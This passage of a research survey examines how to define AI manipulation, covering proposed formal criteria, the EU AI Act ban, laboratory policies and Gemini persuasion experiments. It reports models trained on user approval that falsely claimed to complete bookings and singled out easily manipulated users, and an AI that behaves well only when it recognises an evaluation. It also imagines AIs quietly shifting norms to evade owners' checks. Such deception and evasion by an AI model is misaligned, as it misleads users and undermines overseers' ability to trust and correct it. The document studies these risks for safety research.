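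They are more confident that manipulation has to be covert. They say that an influence people know about is persuasion if those people agree to it and coercion if they do not. The recovering alcoholic is a counterexample to this as well. She knew what her colleague was doing and did not agree to it, but he did not coerce her. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition of coercion as leaving someone with only one acceptable choice, and she could always have refused the drink.

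### Explanation and manipulation use the same methods

Stuart Armstrong, who proposed the earlier barometer example, doubts that anyone can separate manipulation from explanation by looking at the means, because a clever manipulator would do the same things as a well-meaning explainer. Suppose a well-meaning AI knows much more than its owner and wants to explain something important. It will simplify, leave out irrelevant details and some that are arguably relevant, emphasise whatever helps the owner to understand, and play down whatever would cause confusion.

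In the vault, one night's records might run to thousands of pages, and the owner might have five minutes to read. An honest AI reports that somebody tried the east door at two in the morning and that the lock held. An AI that wants a bigger security budget might report the same thing and leave out that the visitor was probably the cleaner. That omission looks manipulative, but the honest AI also left out hundreds of details because it judged them unimportant. No simple rule would forbid the omission about the cleaner and allow all of the honest AI's omissions.

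Requiring the AI to tell the truth does not solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues note that someone who wants to stop a friend from flying can talk about real recent crashes. Sunstein, in *Manipulation*, describes an airline ticket on sale for "just $199" that costs $299 after extra fees. The seller has deceived the buyer without saying anything false. Sunstein also asks about a political advertisement that quotes an opponent accurately but out of context, over ugly photographs and terrifying music. Armstrong argues that an AI could manipulate people even while telling them the whole truth, by choosing the order in which it presents the facts.

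For Armstrong, the only difference left is whether people understand the situation better afterwards. But this test judges influence by its results, whereas people usually think of manipulation in terms of the means used. The test would also reward the AI for producing a particular state of mind in its owner, which is close to what the designer wanted to prevent. Armstrong does not consider the situation hopeless, because designers can still ban extreme practices and an AI whose values are close to its owner's will have less need to manipulate.

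### Accurate data that leads to a worse choice

Even improving a person's understanding may not be enough, as one reader of Armstrong's argument showed with two slot machines, A and B. A person expects A to pay 1 per play on average and B to pay 2. In fact, A pays 1/2 and B pays 2/3. Both estimates are too high, but they are in the right order, so the person plays the better machine, B.

Now someone shows the person many accurate results from B and none from A. The estimate for B falls to about 2/3, while the estimate for A stays at 1. The person switches to A and earns 1/2 per play instead of 2/3, a loss of a quarter. Yet the person's beliefs have become more accurate:

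| | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Total error | Machine chosen | True average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data | 1 | 2 | 1/2 + 4/3 = 11/6 | B | 2/3 |
| After the data | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 | A | 1/2 |

It does not take much data. Suppose the person's uncertainty about B's average and the random variation in each payment both have a variance of 1. After *n* results that average 2/3, the best estimate for B is

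(2 + *n* × 2/3) / (1 + *n*)

This equals 1 after three results and about 0.93 after four, so four typical results are enough to make the person switch.

The reader thought this should count as manipulation if someone did it on purpose. Under the view that manipulation bypasses reason, it would not count, because the person reasons well from the data. Under the trickery view, it could count because the data directs too much attention to B. Under the hidden-influence view, it could count if the person does not know that anyone chose to leave out A. But an AI that had data only on B and shared it in good faith would cause the same loss with the same numbers. To tell the two cases apart, someone would have to know what else the AI knew and why it said nothing about A.

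The damage may not last. If the person keeps playing A and learns from the results in the same way, after three typical plays the estimate for A falls to 0.625, below 2/3, and the person returns to B. But many important choices, such as whether to have an operation, happen only once.

### What a definition might still do

The same reader did not share Armstrong's pessimism, because Armstrong had shown that some simple definitions of manipulation fail, and it is much harder to show that no definition could succeed. That is correct, but it doesn't give designers a definition to use in the meantime. The word may also cover several different ideas, or the right definition may be too complicated for anyone to grasp.

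Another reader questioned whether understanding is so hard to measure, since teachers test it all the time. Armstrong replied that some religious groups regard secular schooling as indoctrination, so judging whether teaching has manipulated a student requires us to apply some of our own values. He added that greater understanding tends to change people's values, for example by making them more individualistic and less respectful of tradition. He welcomes those changes but understands why others object.

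His reply is less convincing for a question about a diamond than for an education, because an owner who can correctly say whether the stone is in the room has understood what matters, whatever the owner thinks of tradition. A well-chosen test would also reveal the trick with the slot machines. If asked which machine pays more, the person would answer correctly before seeing the data and wrongly afterwards. Choosing the question is hard, though, because a test that asked only about B would show a large improvement.

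The second reader also suggested defining what an AI may do instead of what it may not. This approach has a precedent in computer security, where a system that blocks everything except approved programs is usually safer than one that allows everything except known threats. Similarly, it may be easier to describe good explanation than to list every kind of manipulation. The reader proposed that an AI could estimate what a person believes and wants, then share the facts that would be most valuable to that person.

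The slot machines are a problem for this proposal if the AI measures value by the person's own expectations. By those expectations, free information never makes a decision worse on average, so the person would accept the data on B. An AI that knows the true payments could instead predict what the person would do with the data and withhold it if the result would be worse. But it would then be choosing which facts to share for their effect on the person's behaviour, as a manipulator does.

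A list of permitted methods could avoid this with cruder rules. For instance, an AI that helps someone choose between options might have to present the same kind of evidence about each, or none. This rule would have protected the person at the slot machines, but it would also stop an AI that has data only on B from sharing it, even when B is the worse machine.

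## Defining manipulation by comparison with an uninfluenced person

An AI could follow every rule about permitted methods and still leave a person with desires they would not otherwise have had. Several researchers therefore compare what the person ends up wanting with a reference point instead of judging the AI's methods. The simplest reference point is what the person would have wanted if the AI had done nothing.

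### If the AI had done nothing

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give an exact version of this comparison. They write θ for a person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. They then compare how θ develops over time under the AI's policy π with how it develops under an inaction policy. The AI influences the person if

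P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | inaction)

This defines influence but leaves open which influence is bad. Max Harms works on corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. In 2024 he proposed penalising all influence on a person's values until someone finds a better rule. He scores a policy by how much it empowers the person, multiplied by how similar the person's likely values are to what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. He suggests exp(−*D*) as one measure of similarity, where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

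Suppose the vault's owner has a 10% chance of coming to care about the people who mined the diamond if the AI does nothing, and a 50% chance if the AI describes how they worked. Then

*D* = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) ≈ 0.51

The similarity is exp(−0.51) = 0.6, so the AI loses 40% of its score for an accurate description. It would lose the same 40% for lies about the miners that had the same effect.

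The stopgap discourages brainwashing by any method, without anyone having to list the methods. But Harms admits that it discourages even a conversation about the history of philosophy. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, argued that the problem is worse than Harms allowed, because plain factual information can change what a person wants.

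Harms replied in a comment on the post that he meant terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake. He gave the example of a recent drive home when an accident had closed the road. Learning this made him take a detour but didn't change what he valued. His rule would allow an AI to pass on such news, but not to tell intense stories about the suffering of pigs that make someone care more about pigs. Byrnes then conceded that he might have overstated his criticism.

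With this distinction, people can learn most everyday facts without the AI losing points, but the AI would still lose points if the owner learned about the miners. A rule about terminal values also does not cover the slot machine trick, because the person wanted money both before and after seeing the selective data. Any protection would have to come from the part of the score that measures empowerment.

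Other people's influence is also a problem. If a cult would have recruited the owner while the AI did nothing, the AI scores best by letting it happen, or even by doing the recruiting itself if the cult fails. Harms accepts this criticism and suggests comparing the AI with one that freezes for only a minute. The owner's values would hardly change in a minute, so the AI could build a fortress against recruiters if the owner asked for one.

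However, a reference point that moves with the person penalises gradual influence very little. If the AI raises the owner's chance of caring about the miners from 10% to 50% by one percentage point a minute, the forty divergences add up to about 0.01, compared with 0.51 for making the whole change at once.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) uses the shifts in users' preferences that random recommendations would cause as one reference point. In simulations, systems penalised for departing from such "safe shifts" stayed significantly closer to them. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) objects that some users welcome the way a system changes their tastes. A designer would have to know which preferences users want to have in order to tell welcome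 changes from unwelcome ones.

### Letting the uninfluenced person judge

A designer can use the uninfluenced person's desires to evaluate everything the AI does, rather than penalising change. Carroll and colleagues test this idea with an example in which an AI can show conspiracy theories to a user named Bob. Bob rates the first one at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. An AI that maximises Bob's ratings as they come in will convert him if it has at least three steps, since −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. If every step is instead rated according to Bob's original desires, the AI doesn't show him any conspiracy theories.

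The same rule goes wrong for Derek, in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life if he had it. Left alone, he keeps the ambition and never acts on it. An AI that acts on his ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, unhappy. The AI has changed his desires by following the ones he started with.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits bad influence or is too cautious to be practical. When they forbid any departure from the person's natural development, doing nothing is the only acceptable policy in most of their examples. Their own proposal allows a policy only if every version of the person that could result likes it at least as much as inaction, which again leaves only inaction in Bob's case.

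They also point out that different situations can have the same ratings. Suppose the AI offers Bob piano lessons, which he dreads at first and then loves. The ratings are still −100 and +100, but many people would now want the AI to encourage him. A formula that uses only these ratings has to treat the two cases alike, so whatever distinguishes them must come from outside the formula.

### What the person would conclude after ideal reflection

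Byrnes considers a more generous reference point, the conclusions a person would eventually reach alone with unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. Under this definition, an AI gives counsel when it moves the person toward those conclusions and manipulates when it moves them away. Accurate information about the miners would then usually count as counsel, and the AI could protect the owner from the cult.

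But reflection may have no single result. One of Byrnes's commenters imagines a list of experiences that change how much a person cares about cats compared with dogs, with each experience having half the effect of the one before. If three experiences that favour cats come first and three that favour dogs follow, the person moves toward cats by

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 − 1/16 − 1/32 − 1/64 ≈ 0.77

If the dog experiences come first, the person moves toward dogs by the same amount. So even someone who eventually has every relevant experience could end up on either side depending on the order, and an AI that chose the order would determine which side.

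The commenter was explaining a proposal, from an appendix to ARC's vault report, to consult many possible future selves instead of one ideal self. Roughly, the AI may take an action only if the future selves that would result from all its possible actions approve of that action on balance. The cat lovers and dog lovers then cancel out. The proposal also blocks an irresistible advertisement for paperclips, because most of the selves never saw the advertisement and would be horrified by the world it leads to.

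This works less well without symmetry. If one experience moves people toward cats by 1 and nothing moves them back, the answer depends on how much weight goes to the future selves who had that experience. Equal weights give 1/2, but other weights are just as easy to defend. The future selves also need an AI that honestly tells them what happened in each possible world. Building one requires a solution to eliciting latent knowledge, so this definition could not help solve that problem.

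Byrnes also worries that a person given unlimited time to reflect might go mad, and that ideal reflection might lead only some people to true beliefs. He adds that an AI that acted on the conclusions it imagined its owner would reach might ignore the owner's present instructions.

Another commenter would judge a change of mind by whether people trust the process that produces it, without asking where it ends. People normally defer to their later opinions. If you knew that tomorrow morning you would think rain 80% likely, you should think so now. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen called this the reflection principle. It has exceptions, since nobody should defer to the opinions they will hold when drunk. The commenter calls a change legitimate if it comes from a process that deserves such trust. This explains why people refuse heroin even when they predict they would enjoy it and want more.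 Byrnes likes the word "legitimate" but thinks it only labels a complicated set of human wishes. The commenter also expects a full account of legitimacy to be as complex as human values.

### Having no stake in the answer

All these comparisons require predictions about people in situations that may never happen. A simpler requirement would be that the AI not optimise for what the person ends up wanting. The AI could still supply relevant information that might change the person's desires, but it would not choose the information to change them in a particular direction.

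In the slot machine example, an AI that hides the results for machine A to make the person switch breaks this rule, while an AI that only has results for machine B does not. One of Byrnes's commenters suggests that an AI that wants a world full of pink ponies will steer everyone toward ponies, whatever they liked before, whereas good advice leads people with different tastes to different choices. Testers could look for this by running the same AI with simulated users who want opposite things and checking whether they all end up making the same choice. The test works better for desires than for facts, since a good arithmetic teacher also leads everyone to the same answers.

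The rule does not work for teaching. Byrnes wants advanced AI to discover important and unintuitive things, especially about AI safety, and explain them to people. He compares a good explainer to a disagreeable nerd who notices where people are confused and works out how to correct the confusion. Such an explainer is optimising people's beliefs, which are entangled with their desires. He doubts that an AI could explain something difficult without caring whether anyone understood it. Path-specific objectives have the same drawback, since marking the owner's beliefs as delicate removes the AI's reason to teach as well as its reason to deceive.

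Some commenters think a narrower rule would still work. The AI could aim for people to understand the evidence and the arguments, without aiming for any particular conclusion. If they understood an argument and rejected it out of prejudice, the AI would not try further to persuade them. Another suggestion is that an AI helping a company write the rules for its future models could explain the relevant considerations, but could not frame them to get the rules it prefers. If it thought a rule was dangerous, it would have to say so in an open note.

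Separating understanding from agreement seems to be the best available fix, but it does not protect people from an AI that is sincerely wrong. Another commenter observes that a conspiracy theorist who wants you to understand the evidence feels the same way the helpful nerd does.

### Limiting impact and increasing people's power

Some researchers hope to avoid manipulation without mentioning desires. Changing a person's goals tends to have large effects, so limiting an AI's total impact might rule manipulation out. Byrnes replies that good advice has large effects too. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes an impact limit only one of five objectives in strict order of priority. The others are deference, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness and a bounded reward for the task. The impact limit extends attainable utility preservation, a method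 that penalises an AI for changing how well it could achieve a range of other goals. Truthfulness is a separate objective, so the design does not rely on the impact limit alone to distinguish lies from explanations.

Another option is to aim for human power directly. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose AI systems whose overriding objective is to empower designated people to guide, correct and control them. *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* measures something similar as the maximum mutual information between the human's policy and the AI's later policy, which is roughly how much the human can change what the AI does. Its informal definition also requires that the AI not manipulate the human, but the formula has no separate term for manipulation.

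Harms notes that an AI which only maximised a person's power would manipulate them by reshaping their values whenever that made them more powerful, so he added the similarity term. He later found a worse flaw in his measure of power. The measure subtracts a baseline in which people's actions match their values, as they normally do. An AI could therefore raise its score by ruining the world whenever people's actions match their values. Harms now offers the formula only as a cautionary example.

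### Byrnes's argument from free will

So many definitions have failed that there may be nothing to define, and Byrnes offers a possible explanation. He thinks people intuitively picture a choice as coming from a self that nothing else causes. If Ahmed presses a button for his own reasons, we trace the press back only to him, but if he presses it because Bob lied about what it does, we trace it back to Bob's will and say that Bob manipulated him. Causes behind a person's own will seem to weaken their agency, so someone who learns that a hormone from an empty stomach produces the wish to eat may feel slightly like a puppet.

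We also call influence "manipulation" when we dislike it and "counsel" or "inspiration" when we like it. Byrnes thinks this is consistent with the same account, because people treat welcome motives as part of their free will and unwelcome ones as intrusions on it.

Biology, upbringing and circumstance cause even a person's deepest desires. Byrnes expects capable AI systems to learn this and to plan with concepts that match the world. An AI with an accurate model of Ahmed would predict how every possible conversation changes his desires, including one in which the AI says nothing. Nothing in its world model would correspond to a point where it should stop tracing the causes of those desires. Byrnes compares this to balancing a pile of rocks, where it makes no sense to ask whether one is letting the rocks be themselves.

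The AI might keep the everyday concept of manipulation alongside its accurate one. Similarly, the Moon still seems to follow a NASA engineer on a walk at night, even if the engineer calculates its orbit correctly at work. But engineers plan flights using the calculated orbit, and Byrnes fears that an AI would likewise plan without its everyday concept of manipulation. He also finds the human precedent discouraging, because people who become skilled at influencing others usually keep doing it and call it leadership.

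Evidence for this argument's claim about where the concept came from gives little support to its claim that no useful definition exists. People had a concept of heat long before they had a correct theory of it, yet temperature turned out to be measurable. Byrnes similarly points out that intuitive physics is wrong in places, but that many of its concepts correspond to something in real physics. He explained in the comments that he described the intuition partly to make readers take seriously the possibility that no definition exists.

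Byrnes's case for the stronger claim therefore rests on the proposals he reviews, and he rejects some of them for reasons specific to his own work. He studies AI whose motivations would resemble those of the human brain, and his ideas for giving it goals cover only simple, concrete ones. He sets aside ideal reflection partly because he does not know how to train such an AI to care about it, which does not show that the definition is wrong. He also presents his conclusion as a guess.

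Part of the concept of manipulation can be defined without free will. One commenter notes that an AI can tell a person falsehoods that predictably lead them to serve the AI's preferences instead of their own. This description requires only beliefs, preferences and causes. It covers deception, but not cases where an AI changes the person's preferences. Abram Demski's idea of Vingean agency has a similar limit. It defines an agent as something whose results are easier to predict than its actions, such as a chess grandmaster who will predictably win with moves nobody can foresee. If an AI brainwashed a person into loving paperclips, and the person then made brilliant plans to produce them, the person would still be an agent in this sense.

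An accurate world model probably also contains some trace of the everyday concept of manipulation. An AI that predicts people well has to predict when they will complain of manipulation, so it needs some representation of what prompts the complaint, whether or not uncaused choices exist. Researchers might find that representation with a probe. However, the representation would track people's reactions, and an AI that can change those reactions may not treat them as a limit on its behavior.

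### Whether a mind needs the concept internally

In the most ambitious reply to Byrnes, John Wentworth argues that general intelligence works by splitting problems into smaller ones and assigning them to its parts. A part pursuing one subgoal could often do better by taking over a part pursuing another. If this happened all the time, the system could not solve complicated problems, so any general intelligence must have some way to stop its parts from manipulating one another. Wentworth guesses that there is one natural way to do this. If so, a precise concept of non-manipulation exists, although he admits that his argument does not show what it is.

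Byrnes answers with the example of someone who wants to wear a wet sweater in ten minutes. The hottest dryer setting would dry it in time but shrink it. Byrnes thinks the mind has no separate part devoted to drying, which is why no such part solves the problem by deleting the goal of looking nice. He compares planning to studying one corner of a large painting while keeping the rest in the back of the mind. The lesson for AI would then be the familiar one, to keep the supervisor's wishes in mind and drop ideas that would offend the supervisor.

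Wentworth replied that the drying process would take attention away from the other goal rather than delete it, and that people do get so absorbed in a subgoal that they forget what it was for. Byrnes agreed, adding that they later notice the failure and learn from it. Another commenter defended Wentworth's puzzle without assuming separate parts. Someone who needs to buy food may tie a string around a finger as a reminder but will not think of vomiting to become hungrier and buy more, so something keeps the subgoal in line with everything else the person wants.

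Even if Wentworth is right, the solution may not transfer to people and AIs. The parts of one mind serve a common goal, which determines when one part has corrupted another. The vault's owner may not yet know what they want in the long run, so there is no settled goal to judge the AI's influence against.

Byrnes raises this problem against Jacob Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022). He reads Cannell as hoping that an AI will learn what it means to avoid being manipulated and apply the idea to humans. An AI that wants paperclips resists manipulation only because there would be fewer paperclips if it stopped wanting them. People often object to manipulation because they want to protect the process of working out what they want, and such an AI has no similar process.

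Cannell replied that this was not quite his view. He thinks that powerful AI will probably learn to seek power for itself, but that an AI that did only this would be dangerous and sociopathic. He also agreed that an AI devoted to human empowerment might sometimes find that manipulating people best served their long-term potential, as parents sometimes do with children. In his view, every approach to alignment faces this trade-off. That may be true, but it means empowerment does not supply the missing definition of manipulation.

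### Judging case by case

People could rely on judgement instead of a definition. An AI could learn which interactions people regard as manipulative, avoid those, and ask about unclear cases. One of Byrnes's commenters thinks this would work well enough, especially for an AI whose main goal is to follow instructions. The owner could tell it not to do anything the owner would consider manipulative and to report its most questionable behaviour. If it reported that it kept describing futures with pink ponies in an especially attractive way, the owner could tell it to stop.

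Byrnes says people should judge an interaction in advance, because a brainwashed person is glad of the brainwashing afterwards. Consent in advance is useful but imperfect, since some people agree to therapy or coaching and later feel manipulated.

Byrnes's main objection is that an AI could gradually shift the judgement itself. If it wants both to respect social norms and to bring about a particular future, it may slowly change the norms until they permit that future, without ever breaking one. He is unsure how likely this is, since an AI that cared about norms might or might not notice the pattern and disapprove of it.

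Another commenter used the pony example to show how this could happen in a single conversation. The AI could steer the owner away from asking the question that would expose it, or arrange for somebody else to ask. Each step might look acceptable to the owner at the time, even if the owner would have called the whole plan severe manipulation had they heard it beforehand. The first commenter answered that an AI which truly wanted to follow the instruction would use all its intelligence to avoid such tricks. This seems right, but it assumes that training has produced an AI with that motive.

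Developers could make the judgements harder for the AI to influence by recording them before it is in use, or by asking people who have never interacted with it. But recorded judgements will not cover new kinds of influence, and a widely used AI may leave few people it has not influenced.

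## Definitions of manipulation in law, laboratory policy and experiments

Regulators and AI companies have to decide whether particular systems manipulate people, though nobody has found a definition that handles every case. They combine several criteria that philosophers and AI researchers have proposed, and leave the difficult judgments to whoever applies the rule.

### The European Union's ban

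Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which came out the same month, break the ban into four conditions. A system must meet all of them:

1. Someone places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
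3. The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The first condition excludes most research from the prohibition. A developer may experiment in the laboratory with techniques that the Act would forbid in a consumer app, but tests under real-world conditions are not exempt.

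The second condition concerns the means of influence. An AI that imitates a relative's voice to run a scam uses a deceptive technique. A chatbot that sometimes makes things up probably does not, provided the company has warned users, added safeguards and kept the chatbot out of sensitive areas such as health and elections. The word "purposefully" is misleading, because no human needs to intend the manipulation. The Commission accepts that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data (citing Carroll and colleagues) or from training on human feedback. But if the manipulation is "merely incidental" and the company took precautions, the ban does not apply. The guidelines give no test for telling a learned technique from an incidental one, a problem Carroll and colleagues also had with accidents during training.

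The ban also covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist, so it is broader than the hidden-influence definition and could apply to an AI that openly tempted a recovering alcoholic to drink. In one of the Commission's examples of deception, a system deceives its overseers instead of customers. It learns to recognise when it is being evaluated and stops its bad behaviour until the evaluation is over.

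To assess the third condition, authorities compare the influenced person with an uninfluenced one, though much less exactly than the formulas in the previous section. They ask how the technique would affect an average member of the targeted group, or a particular individual if the manipulation is highly personalised. They have to prove only that the system could plausibly change someone's behaviour, not that it did. The Commission considers it manipulation when a system secretly reads shoppers' emotions and offers them expensive products at the moments they are most likely to buy. It considers recommendations based on transparent algorithms and user-controlled preferences to be persuasion. The EU's Court of Justice has held that true statements may mislead consumers if the presentation is misleading, so even accurate information can distort a decision. That reasoning seems to cover the slot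 machine trick, in which someone shows a player real results from only one machine.

The fourth condition narrows the ban the most. In one of the Commission's examples, a well-being chatbot pushes vulnerable users to exercise without rest or water, which could give some of them heart attacks. The ban applies even if the company never intended this. A therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking could use identical techniques, but it is not banned because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. To decide whether harm is significant, authorities consider its severity, its scale, whether it is reversible and how vulnerable the victims are. Bruises usually don't qualify, and the guidelines set no threshold for financial loss.

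If the vault's AI falsely says that the diamond is out for cleaning, and the owner therefore doesn't call the police and the thief escapes, the lie could meet all four conditions. If the AI tells a similar lie while the diamond is safe, it has deceived the owner just as much but probably caused no significant harm. A narrow rule is reasonable for a law with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and the Commission cites the size of the fines as a reason to read the bans narrowly. The same rule would be a poor one for training the vault's AI, because the owner wants accurate reports even when the diamond is safe.

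### Amendments and enforcement

The European Union amended Article 5 in 2026 but left the manipulation ban unchanged. The amendment adds bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. These bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the law firm William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026). The new text uses "manipulates" to mean altering images, not influencing people.

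National authorities enforce most of Article 5. On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained powers over companies that provide general-purpose models. Providers of the most advanced models must address large-scale risks, including harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set about safety and security and another about copyright and training data.

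No decisions under the manipulation ban seem to have been published so far, so its meaning depends heavily on the guidelines. These are not binding, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, points out in *Prohibited practices*.

### The laboratories' own rules

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) defines manipulation by its means, as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. The researchers regard manipulation as harmful in itself, even when it fails, and measure bad results separately.

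They give several reasons for not adopting the AI Act's threshold of significant harm. Researchers cannot ethically cause significant harm in an experiment, and small harms to individuals may add up to a large one for society. Before releasing a model, developers can also observe its behaviour much more reliably than they can predict its effects.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out when a model's abilities call for extra precautions, uses a different criterion. Its 2025 version covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. A chatbot that makes one user feel guilty might be manipulative by the researchers' definition and still be far below the framework's threshold. A model reported to be "below the threshold for harmful manipulation" may therefore still manipulate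 some users.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, also starts from the means of influence. Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's reason, and should appeal to emotion only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. A passage quoted in thezvi's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* lists being non-manipulative separately from being truthful and non-deceptive, so telling the truth is not enough to avoid manipulation. The constitution treats it as a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. For people's reliance on Claude, the Constitution uses a form of later endorsement, based on what they would approve of on reflection.

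The disclosure test helps with one of the hardest earlier cases, the report on the vault. An honest AI can explain why it left out hundreds of details, but an AI that left out the cleaner to get a bigger security budget would be reluctant to explain why. The test is less useful against open pressure, such as nagging, because nothing is hidden. It also relies on the model to judge its own conduct. Anthropic chose this deliberately, arguing in *Claude's new constitution* that fixed rules can work badly in situations nobody anticipated, though it keeps such rules for a few especially high-stakes behaviours.

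In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promises not to let anyone use its models for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. The rule for the model's own conduct depends more on intent. The assistant must not steer users to pursue its own agenda, whether by psychological manipulation, selective emphasis or leaving out relevant facts. This rule would correctly forbid the omission about the cleaner and allow the honest AI's omissions, but a reader of the two reports would still have to work out which AI had an agenda.

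### Experiments with simulated users

Researchers who want to count manipulation need a more definite standard than these rules. In 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models to win approval from users simulated by a language model. The models learned to manipulate and deceive. In one setting, a model that could not complete a booking learned to tell the user it had done so, which earned a better rating than admitting the failure. When only 2% of users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else.

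This experiment mainly measured the method of manipulation, since another language model judged the replies and no real person changed their mind or came to harm. None of the replies would count as manipulation under the AI Act's definition. The experiment still shows that training on approval can produce manipulation that nobody asked for, and that checking an average conversation could easily miss it.

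Tests with simulated users may poorly predict how often a model manipulates real users. When Akbulut and colleagues told Google's Gemini 3 Pro to manipulate people about public policy, 64.5% of its replies to simulated people contained a manipulative cue, compared with 30.3% of those to real people. They attribute the gap to differences in how simulated and real people converse.

### One experiment, several counts

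Akbulut and colleagues' main results come from nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The studies covered public policy, finance and health. Each participant first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About two-thirds then discussed the subject with Gemini for at least five exchanges, while the rest read cards that favoured one side.

Gemini always had a hidden instruction to argue for a particular side. In one version, the researchers also told it to use manipulative cues. In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or donating part of their payment.

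To measure the method, the researchers had a language model check Gemini's replies about public policy for eight cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and pressure to conform. To measure the effect, they recorded what people believed and did. The public policy results look very different depending on which measure one uses:

| | Gemini told to manipulate | Gemini given only a goal | Cards |
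|---|---|---|---|
| Replies containing a manipulative cue | 30.3% | 8.8% | – |
| Opponents who switched sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| People willing to sign the petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| People willing to donate | 15% | 15% | 12% |

If manipulation is defined by method, Gemini was more than three times as manipulative when told to manipulate. If it is defined by effect, the two versions barely differed, with no statistically significant difference on any of the three measures. If it requires significant harm, there were no cases, because the researchers invented the organisations that would receive the donations and explained this to everyone afterwards.

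The hidden-influence definition would lead to a fourth answer. Gemini concealed its goal in both versions, so nearly every conversation might count as manipulation. The cards might count too, since participants believed they were reading a summary of top search results and did not know that someone had selected one side. Many apparently didn't notice Gemini's bias either. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that it had offered a balanced and objective perspective was 3.7, and 3.5 in the version told to manipulate.

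A definition based on later endorsement would require asking people whether they still approved of their change of mind after learning about the hidden instruction. The researchers did not report asking this, though the debriefing would have been a natural time to do so.

### How much of the effect was manipulation

The largest effects were in finance, where participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. Among people who at first preferred the fund Gemini argued against, 327 switched and 175 did not when Gemini had instructions to manipulate. With the cards, 153 switched and 282 did not. The odds ratio compares the two groups:

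(327 / 175) / (153 / 282) ≈ 3.44

When Gemini had only a goal, the ratio was 3.05. But these figures include ordinary persuasion, so Akbulut and colleagues call the measure persuasive efficacy. People may understand two funds better from a conversation than from a few cards. A third group, talking to a Gemini without a hidden goal, would have helped separate the effect of the bias from that of the conversation.

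The results also depend on the comparison with cards. In the health study, where people chose between two invented food supplements, Gemini given only a goal strengthened fewer existing preferences than the cards did, with an odds ratio of 0.73. The cards in that study looked like reviews from other users and were unusually convincing. The cut-offs matter too, because someone who moves from 49 to 51 counts as having switched sides, while someone who makes the much larger move from 5 to 45 does not.

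The number of manipulative cues in a conversation does not predict its effect well. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them where it maligned other groups or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. These are correlations, and Gemini may, for instance, have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

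Other persuasion experiments raise the same problem. Akbulut and colleagues cite 2025 work by Hackenburg and colleagues, which found that models persuaded people about politics mainly by giving them many factual claims, with personalisation adding little. The Google DeepMind definition counts this as rational persuasion if the claims are true and fairly chosen, however many people change their minds, but much of the same effect might count as manipulation if the claims are false or one-sided. To classify it, someone would have to check the claims and look for what the model left out.

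### Whether raters can apply a definition

Applying even a short list of cues requires a lot of judgement. The language model that looked for cues agreed with experts 94.8% of the time on clear examples, but with human raters only 57.3% of the time on a harder set that included many borderline replies.

People did not agree with one another either. Experts labelled a small number of the hard cases. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for chance), was 0.15 between the experts and the language model and −0.046 between the experts and ordinary raters. The sample was small and deliberately difficult, so these figures are weak evidence about typical replies. But a definition is most needed for borderline replies, and this one was written down with examples. Under it, for example, a reply appeals to fear if it exaggerates a real danger or invents a new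 one, so a rater has to know how large the danger is.

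## How measurement tampering detection is set up and tested

Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research built four datasets in which every example has a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a list in a computer program contains a particular object. These outcomes are not open to dispute in the way borderline cases of manipulation are, so the researchers can grade a detector by whether it gets the outcome right, without first deciding which influences on a measurement are illegitimate.

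### The task

Each example has a text *x* describing a situation, several yes-or-no measurements *m*₁, …, *m*ₖ, and a yes-or-no outcome *y*. Whoever builds the detector sees the text and the measurements but not the outcome. The examples come in two groups:

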